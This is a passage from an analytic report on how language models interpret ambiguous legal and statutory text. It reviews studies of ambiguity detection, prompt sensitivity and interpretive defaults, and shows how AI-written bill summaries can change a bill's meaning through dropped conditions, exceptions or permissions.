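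But a model can also reveal ambiguity by explaining both readings, which would be ideal in a bill summary. Su and Cardie sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so this kind of response would presumably count as an answer. Their figures show that models rarely ask for clarification, but are weaker evidence about how often models mention a second reading.

Chen and colleagues got worse results when they asked three open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters whether questions were ambiguous. They scored each method by how often it ranked an ambiguous question above a clear one, so guessing scores 0.5. On text questions, asking directly scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Their own method, which checks whether answers change after small mechanical edits, scored 0.65 at best. Even that would be a poor basis for telling a legislator that a clause is unambiguous.

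The best evidence on rules, which resemble legislation more than trivia questions do, comes from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues' *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). They wrote 20 university speech policies, from platitudes about a "welcoming environment" to rules modeled on the legal test for incitement. Thirty people applied each policy to 20 real campus controversies. The study rated a policy as more ambiguous when these people disagreed more about what it permitted.

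A language model's direct ratings of the policies' ambiguity correlated only weakly with this disagreement. Having a model play a range of people and judge the same controversies worked better, with a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Dong and colleagues designed a second set of policies so that how decisive a rule sounded was a poor guide to how much people would disagree about it. On that set, the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. They built the set to expose this weakness, so the result is little evidence of how common the problem is. Still, the results suggest that asking a model whether a city hospital qualifies for a grant is more useful than asking whether the grant bill is ambiguous.

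The models these studies compared on questions and sentences all date from 2025 or earlier, so the chatbots now used in Congress may do better. Getting models to mention the ambiguity they recognize may prove harder than improving their recognition, because a more capable model could still tend to answer directly.

### Ambiguity collapse

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) introduced the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would ordinarily argue over it. A bill summary does this when it replaces wording that has several readings with wording that has only one, without saying so. The definition also covers vagueness, so a chatbot that declares without qualification that a spill report made after six hours is "prompt" could be an example. It excludes terms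 that clearly have one correct sense, so a summary that gives only the checklist reading of the safety valve no longer counts.

Judges also turn several readings into one, but a court publishes its reasons, and a higher court can reverse it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a chatbot's interpretation usually lacks these safeguards, and that people often treat its polished answer as final. The same model may also interpret the same term for a very large number of users, so a misreading it tends to repeat can affect every office that uses it, rather than the single office affected when a staffer misreads a bill.

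Their taxonomy divides the risks into those that affect how people reason, those that distort a particular answer, and those that spread as people reuse answers. One risk of reuse is "interpretive lock-in", where an early choice becomes the accepted meaning. The AI summary on BillTrack50 that apparently borrowed from an existing one shows how easily wording can be reused. Another risk of reuse is "coalition fracture", where a summary that chooses one reading of the grant bill could break up the majority that the ambiguous wording held together.

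Some evidence suggests that ambiguity does not generally win support. Dong and colleagues analyzed four online policy discussions in Taiwan and Austria and found that more ambiguous proposals did not attract broader agreement from opposing groups. But the participants were members of the public voting on short statements rather than bargaining over a bill, and the researchers accept that ambiguity may still help political elites reach a deal.

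The paper's main legal example is *Snell*, an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. Using a chatbot this way assumes that the question has one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics dispute the second assumption by pointing to unreliable outputs, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues dispute the first. Landscaping can mean improving how land looks, maintaining its natural features, or altering it more generally, and a judge would ordinarily compare such definitions and defend a choice. If a model just answers "yes", the choice of definition looks like a fact about English.

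That criticism applies more strongly to summaries than to judgments. Newsom had to choose a reading, and the lawyers on each side could explain the alternatives to him. Readers of a bill summary may have no one to tell them that it reflects a choice between readings.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose changes at four points:

- **Training:** reward models for listing plausible readings or asking which one the user means.
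- **Deployment:** use inconsistent answers as a warning. In one content-moderation system they describe, a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy, and a case goes to human staff if the verdicts conflict.
- **Interface:** show interpretations side by side, or let users switch between a best guess and a list of alternatives.
- **Incomplete requests:** show users which details the model would otherwise fill in, and let them choose.

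The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these remedies, although Ellinger's training result supports the first. A button for alternatives would probably help least with bills, because a legislator who doesn't suspect a second reading has no reason to press it. Showing both readings by default avoids this problem, but only when the system has found the ambiguity.

### A panel of model interpreters

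Comparing answers from several models can reveal disagreement that one model's answer hides. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested this on rules for chatbots in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, a paper led by researchers at Princeton. They adapted 56 principles from the constitution Anthropic published in 2023, a list of standards for training its Claude models. One resulting rule was "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity".

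Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each read real conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged, yes or no, whether the chatbot's response followed the rule. The researchers calculated the entropy of the five votes on each conversation, using the same formula as in the "or" and "and" example, then averaged the scores over many conversations. A unanimous vote scores 0, a four-to-one vote 0.72 and a three-to-two vote 0.97.

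For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed 94 percent of the time on a rule about recognizing a right to universal equality. Many of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality, and it is unclear from the rule whether a response about a cake recipe, for example, must still recognize that right.

The first remedy, which the paper calls interpretive constraints, was to tell every judge to read the rule the same way. The researchers wrote 12 instructions based on legal canons and theories, including the canon against surplusage and *expressio unius*. They tried each on the five rules that caused the most disagreement and measured the average entropy over 5,000 conversations.

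| Rule | No instruction | Most helpful instruction | Least helpful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (*expressio unius*) | 0.79 (literal wording) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (against surplusage) | 0.71 (three tied) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (*expressio unius*) | 0.67 (add nothing to the text) |
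| Minimize unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (purpose and one other tied) | 0.55 (*expressio unius*) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 (read parts as compatible) | 0.57 (consistent usage) |

The best instruction for each rule cut entropy by a quarter to a third. Someone who had to pick an instruction in advance would do worse on average. *Expressio unius* helped most with two of the rules and least with a third, and a few instructions increased disagreement. An instruction can also make the judges disagree about conversations they had agreed on. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only the canon against surplusage resolved more disagreement than it created.

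The second remedy, rule refinement, changed the rule's text. Qwen2.5-32B served as 12 interpreters by following each of the 12 instructions separately. A smaller model proposed new wording, and the system favored versions on which the interpreters agreed. One method repeatedly requested revisions and kept the best. The other used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and based some of the reward on staying close to the original text.

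Refinement reduced disagreement much more. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut average entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. The best revisions of the other four rules tested cut entropy by about 72 to 95 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the rules were different and a single model supplied all 12 interpretations.

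Some of the improvement came from changing what the rules required. One original rule required the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Under the revision, it must not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A reply containing only a cake recipe clearly satisfies the revision, but whether it satisfies the original is debatable, because it doesn't discourage torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revision nevertheless found no substantial change in meaning. In a bill summary, replacing a duty to oppose something with a ban on approving it would misstate what someone must do.

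The method that repeatedly asked for revisions could depart much further from the original rule. It turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". He et al. conclude that people need to review the revisions, and acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a revision matches the rule-maker's intent. A bill's sponsors could reasonably use refinement to find and fix an ambiguity before a vote, since they have the authority to choose what the bill should mean, but a summarizer doesn't have that authority.

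Gur-Arieh et al. object to treating disagreement mainly as a defect to remove. The judges may split over what benefits humanity because reasonable people differ on that question, and agreement among the judges could hide this. He et al. accept that ambiguity is sometimes valuable, but their measure can't distinguish a useful compromise from careless drafting. It also can't detect a reading that every judge overlooks. If all five models took the grant bill to cover only rural hospitals, the entropy would be zero, even though the bill leaves the city hospital's claim unresolved.

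## Which readings models choose, and how stable the choice is

A model's interpretive default is the reading it gives when nothing indicates which one to choose. Researchers mostly look for these defaults by asking models direct questions, such as whether an insurance policy covers a particular loss. They reword the question to see whether the answer changes, and compare the answer with those of ordinary people or courts. The main experiments use insurance policies, contracts and court cases, and none involves summarizing a bill.

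### One insurance question in nine formats

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 138 short scenarios adapted from real insurance contracts. Fourteen were open models, from the small, old GPT-2 to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and the other was GPT-4. In one scenario, Steve's policy covers damage to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages his GPS navigation system. Coverage depends on whether a GPS system is an accessory.

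The researchers asked each question in nine formats. In one, they asked whether Steve had coverage, "yes or no", and in another they reversed the order to "no or yes". In others, they asked whether he lacked coverage, asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or offered two lettered options. The facts and the policy were the same in every format, so a reliable model would reach the same conclusion each time.

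The models almost never reached the same conclusion in all nine formats. In 2,061 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with a scenario, the model reached both conclusions at least once. This figure overstates their inconsistency, since it counts pairings where only one of the nine answers differed, and the formats included a double negative that the researchers admit is hard for people too. GPT-4, the steadiest model, reached the same conclusion in at least seven of the nine formats for 125 of the 138 scenarios. But even without the four most disruptive formats, the models as a group gave unanimous answers only a third of the time.

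On the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters denied every claim, and two with 1 billion approved every claim. A summarizer that behaved this way would be consistent, but its choice of reading would not depend on the bill.

An earlier study had put the same scenarios to 1,338 people in the United States. Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of people who thought the policy covered the claim with how strongly each model favored that answer. On the plain yes-or-no question, the strength of the model's answer accounted for 60 percent of the variation in people's answers for GPT-4 and 52 percent for the best Llama model. With a cutoff between yes and no chosen using the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority's view 83 percent of the time. Approving every claim would have matched it 61 percent of the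 time.

GPT-4 badly misjudged whether an artist's home insurance covered a paint spill. The policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". The artist fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered this, presumably because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 strongly favored coverage. The prompt told the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", which may have drawn its attention away from "water". A chatbot could make the same mistake when a legislator asks it about one phrase in a bill.

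GPT-4 did about equally well on real court disputes. Purushothama and colleagues report that it agreed with most non-lawyers in 78 percent of the cases that Martínez collected, and in 83 percent of those where non-lawyers had a clear majority view. Judges did no better, but Purushothama and colleagues argue that a judge should still hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

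### Paraphrases and stray remarks

Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested fewer questions with far more wordings. For *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), he had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions. According to Scher's *Beyond Words* (2025), GPT-4o was sometimes completely confident of one answer and, after a slight rewording, just as confident of the opposite.

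Choi also asked eight models and 1,007 people a set of questions about ordinary meaning. On his measure of agreement, the models scored 0.051 and the people 0.285. One model's answer was almost no help in predicting another's. People didn't agree closely either, but one person's answer gave some indication of another's.

Purushothama and colleagues point out that Claude's paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, so GPT-4o may have reversed some of its answers because it received different questions. The nine fixed formats in the insurance study largely avoid this problem, but they still changed the models' answers.

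Carissa Chen ran the largest of these experiments, sending more than 800,000 queries to 16 commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The queries used 100 historical questions about the meaning of legal texts. According to Harvard Law School, she found that the same model might answer the same question differently a few months later. Irrelevant remarks also influenced answers. For example, telling a model that red is the best color in the world affected its answer about whether a tomato is a vegetable. The school's account doesn't say how often either kind of change occurred.

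Requests for summaries often contain remarks of this kind. A staffer may mention the member's party, the district or the newsletter the summary is for. Given Chen's result, these details might affect which reading the summary gives, even when they are irrelevant to what the bill means.

### GPT-4 Turbo and eight federal rulings

Scher studied the task of telling ambiguous text from clear text, which is closer to a summarizer's problem. He chose eight rulings that the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit issued between January 2023 and January 2025. In each, the outcome depended on how to interpret a text, and the court stated whether that text was ambiguous.

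For each ruling, Scher gave GPT-4 Turbo 100 paraphrases of the disputed question and asked for a number from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). Instead of using the number the model printed, he took the five numbers it considered most likely and weighted each value *v* by its probability *p*:

score = Σ p × v

If the model gave "100" a probability of 0.7 and "50" a probability of 0.3, the score would be 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85. Scher treated a score near either end of the scale as a sign that the text was clear to the model, and a score near the middle as a sign that it was ambiguous.

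| Question for GPT-4 Turbo | Average score | Ninth Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does "time of authorized attendance" at work include waiting in a security line? | 66 | Ambiguous |
| Does "function or duty" cover only duties that an official can't delegate? | Almost 100 | Clear, but other judges disagreed |
| Are airport screeners officers with power to "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests"? | 32 | Clear |
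| Is selling the partners' crops a "farming activity"? | 98 | Ambiguous |
| Does "charged with" in a treaty include informal charges? | 43 | Clear |
| Does "on the date of the decedent's death" apply to both "receives" and "has"? | Overwhelmingly yes | Clear, but a dissenter disagreed |
| Did a man who dragged a woman into a cornfield "abduct" her? | 99 | Clear |
| Can a pistol loaded with 17 rounds accept a "large capacity magazine"? | 100 | Ambiguous, but another judge disagreed |

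The model matched the majority's view on ambiguity in four of the eight cases. Even the match on security lines was unstable. The scores clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so the average of 66 does not reflect consistent mild doubt. Someone who asked the question once could have received a confident yes or a confident no.

The variation in GPT-4 Turbo's answers would also have been a poor warning of ambiguity. Its answers varied widely in three of the eight cases, those about security lines, airport screeners and informal charges. Only one of these was among the five cases in which at least one judge found the text ambiguous. The other two were among the three cases for which Scher records no judge who found ambiguity. These proportions come from only eight cases and could easily differ in a larger sample.

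The questions may have caused some mismatches. The Sentencing Commission defined a large magazine as one that holds more than 15 rounds, so a pistol loaded with 17 is an easy case. A confident answer about that pistol doesn't show that the model treated "large" as having a clear meaning. The treaty question included the words "charged with" but not the rest of the treaty, which had helped the court decide and which a summarizer would normally have.

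### Defaults on qualifiers and on "or"

The question about the date of death tests the rule of the last antecedent. A federal law makes people personally liable for unpaid estate tax if they receive property from the estate, or have it on the date of the owner's death. The Ninth Circuit majority applied the date only to "has", so an heir who receives property years later can owe the tax. GPT-4 Turbo applied the date to both verbs, as the series-qualifier canon would, so the clause wouldn't cover that heir. A summary that described liability for "people who received or held estate property when the owner died" would reflect the same reading as the model's.

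The screeners' case was about a list of three powers joined by "or". The law requires an officer to have only one of them, and courts treat airport screening as a search, so the Ninth Circuit held that screeners clearly qualify. The model's answers leaned toward no. Scher thinks the model in effect read "or" as "and", requiring all three powers, but he can't be sure because it returned only numbers. Its answers may instead reflect uncertainty about whether screeners are "officers" or whether checking a bag is a search.

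Martínez's disputes over competing canons offer a broader test, but an overall rate of agreement with readers doesn't show whether a model tends to apply a qualifier to the last item or to the whole list. Testing one older model on one tax clause isn't enough to establish a default either. We can only guess how a current chatbot would read "hospitals and clinics that serve rural areas".

### Strict about rules, unstable about words

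In other experiments, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 apply legal rules strictly in cases where human judges bend them. In the GPT-4o experiment, a simulated war crimes appeal, the model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. Federal judges who had decided the same appeal in an earlier study were swayed by sympathy for the defendant but not by precedent.

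A model can be strict in this way and still be unstable about unclear words, because the experiments test different steps. A judge has to decide what a rule means, and then whether to apply it when the result seems harsh. The rewording experiments mainly test the first step, and Posner and Saran mainly tested the second.

Some simple arithmetic shows how one system could behave both ways. Suppose that *s* measures how strongly the text and facts push a model toward "yes", and that the probability of "yes" is

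P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose also that rewording the question can move *s* up or down by as much as 4. If a clear rule gives *s* = 8, the probability of "yes" stays above 98 percent under every rewording. With an unclear word that gives *s* = 0, the same rewordings can move the probability anywhere from 2 to 98 percent. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce GPT-4 Turbo's jumps between confident answers. They don't explain why it was steady on several texts that divided the judges. There, the model may have had a strong default that some of the judges didn't share.

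Strictness causes a different problem when the law is deliberately vague. Legislators often require "reasonable" conduct because no fixed number would suit every case. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models to give numbers for 25 such standards, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs. They asked each model each question 20 times and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people. About half of the people surveyed judged what was reasonable, and the rest judged what was ideal.

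The models' answers often fell within the range of people's answers but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The researchers had removed extreme answers from both groups, so a few eccentric people don't explain the difference in variation. However, the prompt told the models to give a number without any reasoning, so they couldn't say, as a bill summary can, that the answer depends on the circumstances. A summary that changes a bill's "reasonable notice" to "24 hours' notice" narrows the bill by choosing a number that the legislators left out.

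Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers favored governments and corporations more than people's answers did, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. They call for more research to confirm this. If the pattern extends to summaries, a model could make a company's vague duty sound lighter than many of the people protected by that duty would expect.

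*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models were closer to lay intuitions than to legal doctrine on questions about negligence, consent and contracts. For example, models and laypeople both gave social norms more weight than economic considerations when judging negligence. The models often exaggerated or understated the size of such effects, even when they got the direction right.

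### Results from newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Purushothama and colleagues also chose mainly models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because they wanted to test the claim that a model understands ordinary meaning because it was trained on so much text. Except for those on GPT-4, their results are therefore weak evidence about finished chatbots.

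A 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues used GPT-5 on similar insurance scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in wording but still didn't track people's judgments well. If the same held for bill summaries, two offices would be more likely to get the same reading from the model, but it might not be the one most readers would take from the bill.

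Reasoning didn't always help. In *Too Fast, Too Shallow*, Gubelmann and Hongler (2026) ran 196,000 evaluations of constitutional reasoning, and the models got less than 70 percent right. Medium-sized open models without reasoning did better than GPT-4o and the open reasoning models. None of the models consistently worked through the rules slowly and systematically.

Newer models may do better on layered exceptions, which are common in statutes. A harbor law might ban dumping, exempt fishing boats, and then withdraw the exemption near beaches. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) includes a test of 11 construction-insurance scenarios with chains of exceptions. GPT-4.1-mini got 5 right, GPT-5.3 got 7, and GPT-5.4 got all 11, even on a low reasoning setting.

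With so few scenarios, GPT-5.3's true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 35 to 85 percent. Another reason for caution is that the scores changed between versions of the paper. In an early version, GPT-5.3 scored 3 out of 11, which rose to 7 after a correction to the testing software. In later versions, GPT-5.4 scored 7, but that result was withdrawn when a repeat test produced a perfect score.

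### Should judges ask chatbots what words mean?

Many of these experiments respond to a proposal that judges use models as evidence of meaning. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that models can find the ordinary meaning of contract terms in context, measure ambiguity and fill gaps. The existing tools have serious faults, because judges can pick the dictionary that suits them, and surveying the public about every disputed word would be slow and expensive. On this view, a model can be useful without being perfectly accurate, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives.

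Arbel and Hoffman repeatedly asked models whether a loan agreement allowed early repayment, and the models were confident that it didn't. But Scher notes that the court in the real case had found the agreement ambiguous.

In *Snell*, the 2024 trampoline case, Judge Newsom consulted ChatGPT after finding dictionary definitions of "landscaping" inadequate. A definition based on natural features seemed to exclude walkways, and one based on appearance seemed to exclude regrading a yard to keep water away from the house, which Newsom had done himself and considered landscaping. ChatGPT's definition covered changes for "aesthetic or practical purposes", which matched his intuition. The definition didn't affect the result, because the installer had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on playground equipment.

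Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, list the advantages Newsom saw in language models: they learn from ordinary language, can take account of context, are available to anyone, are relatively transparent, and in some ways improve on other methods of measuring usage. His worries included invented answers, the absence of offline speech from the training data, and attempts by lawyers to manipulate the models.

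Newsom tried a more careful method later that year in *Deleon*. A robber had held a cashier at gunpoint without touching him, and the federal Sentencing Guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" the victim. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the phrase ten times each. The wording of the answers varied, but the models consistently treated bodily contact or a physical device as necessary, which is good evidence that this was their default reading. The court nevertheless applied the increase, and Newsom agreed with its decision in full.

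In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) argue that judges shouldn't ask chatbots for the ordinary meaning of a legal term. They dispute that training data reflects natural language use and that developers design chatbots to describe usage correctly. They also show that very small changes to a judge's prompt can produce opposite answers. A judge could make such a change by accident, and a lawyer could keep rewording a question until the chatbot gives the desired answer.

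Purushothama and colleagues add that a model asked about a word probably draws more on writing about language, such as dictionary entries and forum discussions, than on how people use the word. If so, ChatGPT's account of "landscaping" was less independent of the dictionaries than it seemed. It may have been a blend of existing definitions that happened to suit Newsom better than the two he had looked up.

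Judges may also be most tempted to use models when the models are least reliable. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges will consult models mainly in hard cases, where the usual tools give no clear answer. An ordinary chat window adds to the risk because it shows only one answer.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, doubt that stable answers would be enough. They describe an "epistemic gap": nobody has shown that methods using language models to interpret legal text measure what their supporters say they measure. In their view, a large training set, persuasive writing and a predictable algorithm don't close that gap. They also argue that legal interpretation must be legitimate, and that a text doesn't meet this requirement merely because it reads like legal interpretation.

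Better models could overcome the objection about reliability, and the GPT-5 result suggests some progress. The objection about legitimacy would remain, because it concerns who has the authority to settle what a law means.

Both camps accept a smaller role for models. Newsom has since said that judges shouldn't ask a chatbot for the answer to the case. Waldon and colleagues suggest that judges argue with a model, which might raise a point they had missed. Carissa Chen thinks agreement across many models and prompts may identify the easy questions, such as whether a car is a vehicle. However, *Deleon* shows that models can agree with each other and still differ from a court. For summaries, asking a model to list the possible readings is safer than asking it to pick the best one, provided someone checks the list against the text.

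### From direct questions to bill summaries

These results only partly apply to bill summaries. In nearly every experiment, the prompt identified the disputed words, which a request for a summary usually doesn't do. A model might explain the ambiguity in "time of authorized attendance" well when someone asks about it, but pass over the phrase when condensing a 40-page labor bill. Results from direct questions therefore probably overstate how well models would handle ambiguity when summarizing.

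In other respects, these tests probably make models look worse. A yes-or-no question forces the model to choose a reading, but a summary can repeat the disputed phrase without interpreting it. The whole bill may also contain a definition that settles the question, which a model given only one clause wouldn't see. An insurance policy is also a contract between two parties, so a model may not read statutes the way it reads policies.

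Sensitivity to wording seems the result most likely to carry over, because requests for summaries differ far more than the nine formats in the insurance study. One staffer may ask for "three bullets for the boss" and another for "a plain-English explanation for farmers". A researcher could easily test whether such differences change the legal reading by collecting several hundred summaries of the grant bill, varying the request and the model, and counting the summaries in which the city hospital gets a grant, those in which it doesn't, and those that leave the question open.

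## How a summary can change what a bill would do

A summary can misstate a bill even where the text is clear and the model doesn't have to choose between readings. Summarizers drop words, merge provisions, paraphrase, generalize and reorder. If one of these steps changes who must, may or may not do something, or the timing, the summary substantively distorts the bill.

### A grant clause and its summary

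An invented clause shows how much can change in one short sentence:

> The Secretary may award grants to States, tribal organizations, and nonprofit organizations that serve rural areas, subject to the availability of appropriations.

A hurried summarizer might shorten it to this:

> The bill gives grants to rural states, tribes and nonprofits.

The 10-word summary of the 22-word clause makes at least six changes that could affect who gets money, though it sounds like a fair account.

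| Legal element | Bill | Summary | Reading the summary adopts | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | "may award" | "gives" | The grants will happen | "allows" |
| Condition on money | "subject to the availability of appropriations" | Omitted | The money is already there | "if funded" |
| Reach of the qualifier | After the list | Before the list | States must be rural | Keep it after the list |
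| Content of the qualifier | "serve rural areas" | "rural" | Location matters, not service | "serve rural areas" |
| Possible defined term | "tribal organizations" | "tribes" | Only tribes themselves qualify | "tribal organizations" |
| Possible defined term | "States" | "states" | Only the 50 states qualify | "States" |

The clause is ambiguous about who has to serve rural areas. The rule of the last antecedent applies the requirement only to the nonprofits, while the series-qualifier canon applies it to all three groups. The difference matters most to a tribal organization that works only in a city, because practically every State serves some rural areas.

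The summary matches neither reading of the bill. New Jersey is mostly urban but has some rural areas, so it could get a grant under either reading, yet few people would call it a rural state. Moving "rural" also creates a new ambiguity, because the word might now describe only the states. A nonprofit that works entirely in Chicago could then get a grant, which no reading of the bill allows.

A 16-word version avoids all six changes:

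> The bill allows grants, if funded, to States, tribal organizations, and nonprofits that serve rural areas.

The 16-word version preserves the ambiguity because it keeps the qualifier at the end of the list, with no comma before "that". Courts often treat such a comma as a sign that a qualifier covers everything before it, so adding one would favor the series reading. Changing "nonprofits that serve rural areas" to "certain nonprofits" would favor the other reading, because it suggests that only nonprofits face a condition. The 16-word version doesn't name the Secretary, which would take three more words, or include a warning about the ambiguity, which would take another sentence.

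### Duties, permissions and money

Under the clause, a state that meets every condition still has no right to a grant, because the Secretary can choose other applicants. Someone who read only that the bill "gives" grants to states would reasonably expect each eligible state to get one. A summary can safely use "allows" for a permission and "requires" for a duty without getting longer.

Models can make this kind of error in either direction. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), which tested models on turning legal text into logical rules, gives an example of a permission becoming a duty. The law allowed someone to close a complaint once the consumer consented, but the resulting rule required it. The error came from an early version of the prompt and did not recur with later ones. The study also describes models joining conditions with "and"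 where the law called for "or".

*The Deontic Gap* (2026) suggests the opposite risk, that models make duties sound optional. It counted expressions of obligation, such as "must" and "should", in advice from people and from eleven models. In answers to open-ended questions, people used them 47.9 times per 10,000 words and GPT-5 used them 17.1 times. These figures are weak evidence about summaries of bills, because a person asking for advice isn't asking what the law requires, and a summary can express a duty with an ordinary verb such as "requires".

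A summary that drops "subject to the availability of appropriations" also hides the possibility that the program will never be funded. Congress often creates a program in one law and funds it in another. The grant clause creates a program without funding it, so if Congress never appropriates money, nobody gets a grant. Even if the clause used "shall award", the appropriations phrase would make the duty depend on a later decision by Congress.

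A similar mistake can occur when a bill mentions a dollar amount. Suppose the grant bill adds, "There are authorized to be appropriated $50,000,000 for fiscal year 2028." This sentence sets an amount for a later spending bill, which can provide less or nothing. A summary that reads "provides $50 million" treats the authorization as an appropriation, which would make the money available. "Authorizes $50 million" is accurate, but many readers don't know the difference, so "authorizes but does not provide $50 million" is better. Some bills appropriate money directly, and for those "authorizes" would understate the effect.

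### Dropped limits and broader claims

Leaving out a limit usually makes a rule look broader than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured similar broadening in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They looked for three kinds of broad claim: statements about whole categories without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"; findings changed from past to present tense; and descriptions turned into recommendations.

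One study found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar in young people better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, leaving out the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo. A summary of a bill can just as easily leave out its dollar caps and expiry dates.

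The table gives the number of texts with at least one broad claim, out of 100 medical abstracts and the models' summaries of them.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse and roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim across the study. Peters and Chin-Yee can't explain this with confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and none of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad claim by 76 percent, but ordinary chat windows often don't offer that setting.

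Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the systems with experts who summarize medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. But specialists writing for other doctors set a high standard, and a congressional press office may be less careful.

Only part of this evidence carries over to legislation. Changes of tense matter in science because the past tense ties a result to the people studied, and bills have no close equivalent. The most frequent change in the study was dropping a quantity from a statement, which resembles dropping a qualifier from a bill. Turning a finding into a recommendation is the closest parallel to turning "may" into "must", and it was rare. Given a simple request, the four older models did it in 19 of 800 summaries and did the reverse in 30. The study therefore gives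 more reason to worry that summaries will omit limits than that they will exaggerate duties. All the models it tested date from early 2025 or before.

### Exceptions and negatives

Suppose the grant bill has a second subsection: "An organization that has received a grant under section 12 is not eligible, unless it serves a county with no hospital." A summary might reduce this to "groups with a section 12 grant can't apply". That is wrong for a group that serves a county with no hospital, and the group might never apply as a result. "Most groups with a section 12 grant can't apply" would be a poor correction, because the bill doesn't specify how many groups the exception covers. "Groups with a section 12 grant generally can't apply" adds only one word to the original summary and signals that an exception exists.

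*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent scope omission" for this kind of error, in which a model applies the general rule and drops an exception without any sign that it has done so. The researchers built a test from 2,290 provisions, mostly of Chinese law, with some US tax law, European privacy law and company policies. Models had to mark each rule and exception and link every exception to the rule it limits.

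GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.55 to 0.64 out of 1 for finding exceptions in passages that contained them, but only 0.22 to 0.25 for linking the parts of a provision correctly. GPT-5.2's linking score was 0.22 for passages with no exceptions and 0.18 for those with one layer of exceptions, but it fell to 0.07 when exceptions had their own exceptions, as in the section 12 example. The drop persisted among passages of similar length, so longer text doesn't explain it.

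These scores probably make the models look worse at understanding exceptions than they are. The test required exact pointers to the text in a strict format, and many wrong answers were close to the right structure. Trained annotators produced exactly the same links only 66 percent of the time before they discussed their differences. A summarizer also doesn't have to draw a diagram. In the small insurance test described earlier, which included chains of exceptions, GPT-5.4 got all 11 scenarios right. Still, a model that attaches an exception to the wrong rule could easily write a fluent summary with the same mistake.

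Summaries can also misstate prohibitions. If a bill provides that the Secretary "may not reject an application solely because the applicant is new", a summary might read "the bill guarantees grants to new applicants". This turns a ban on one reason for rejection into a right to a grant. "Bars rejecting applicants just for being new" is just as short and states the rule correctly.

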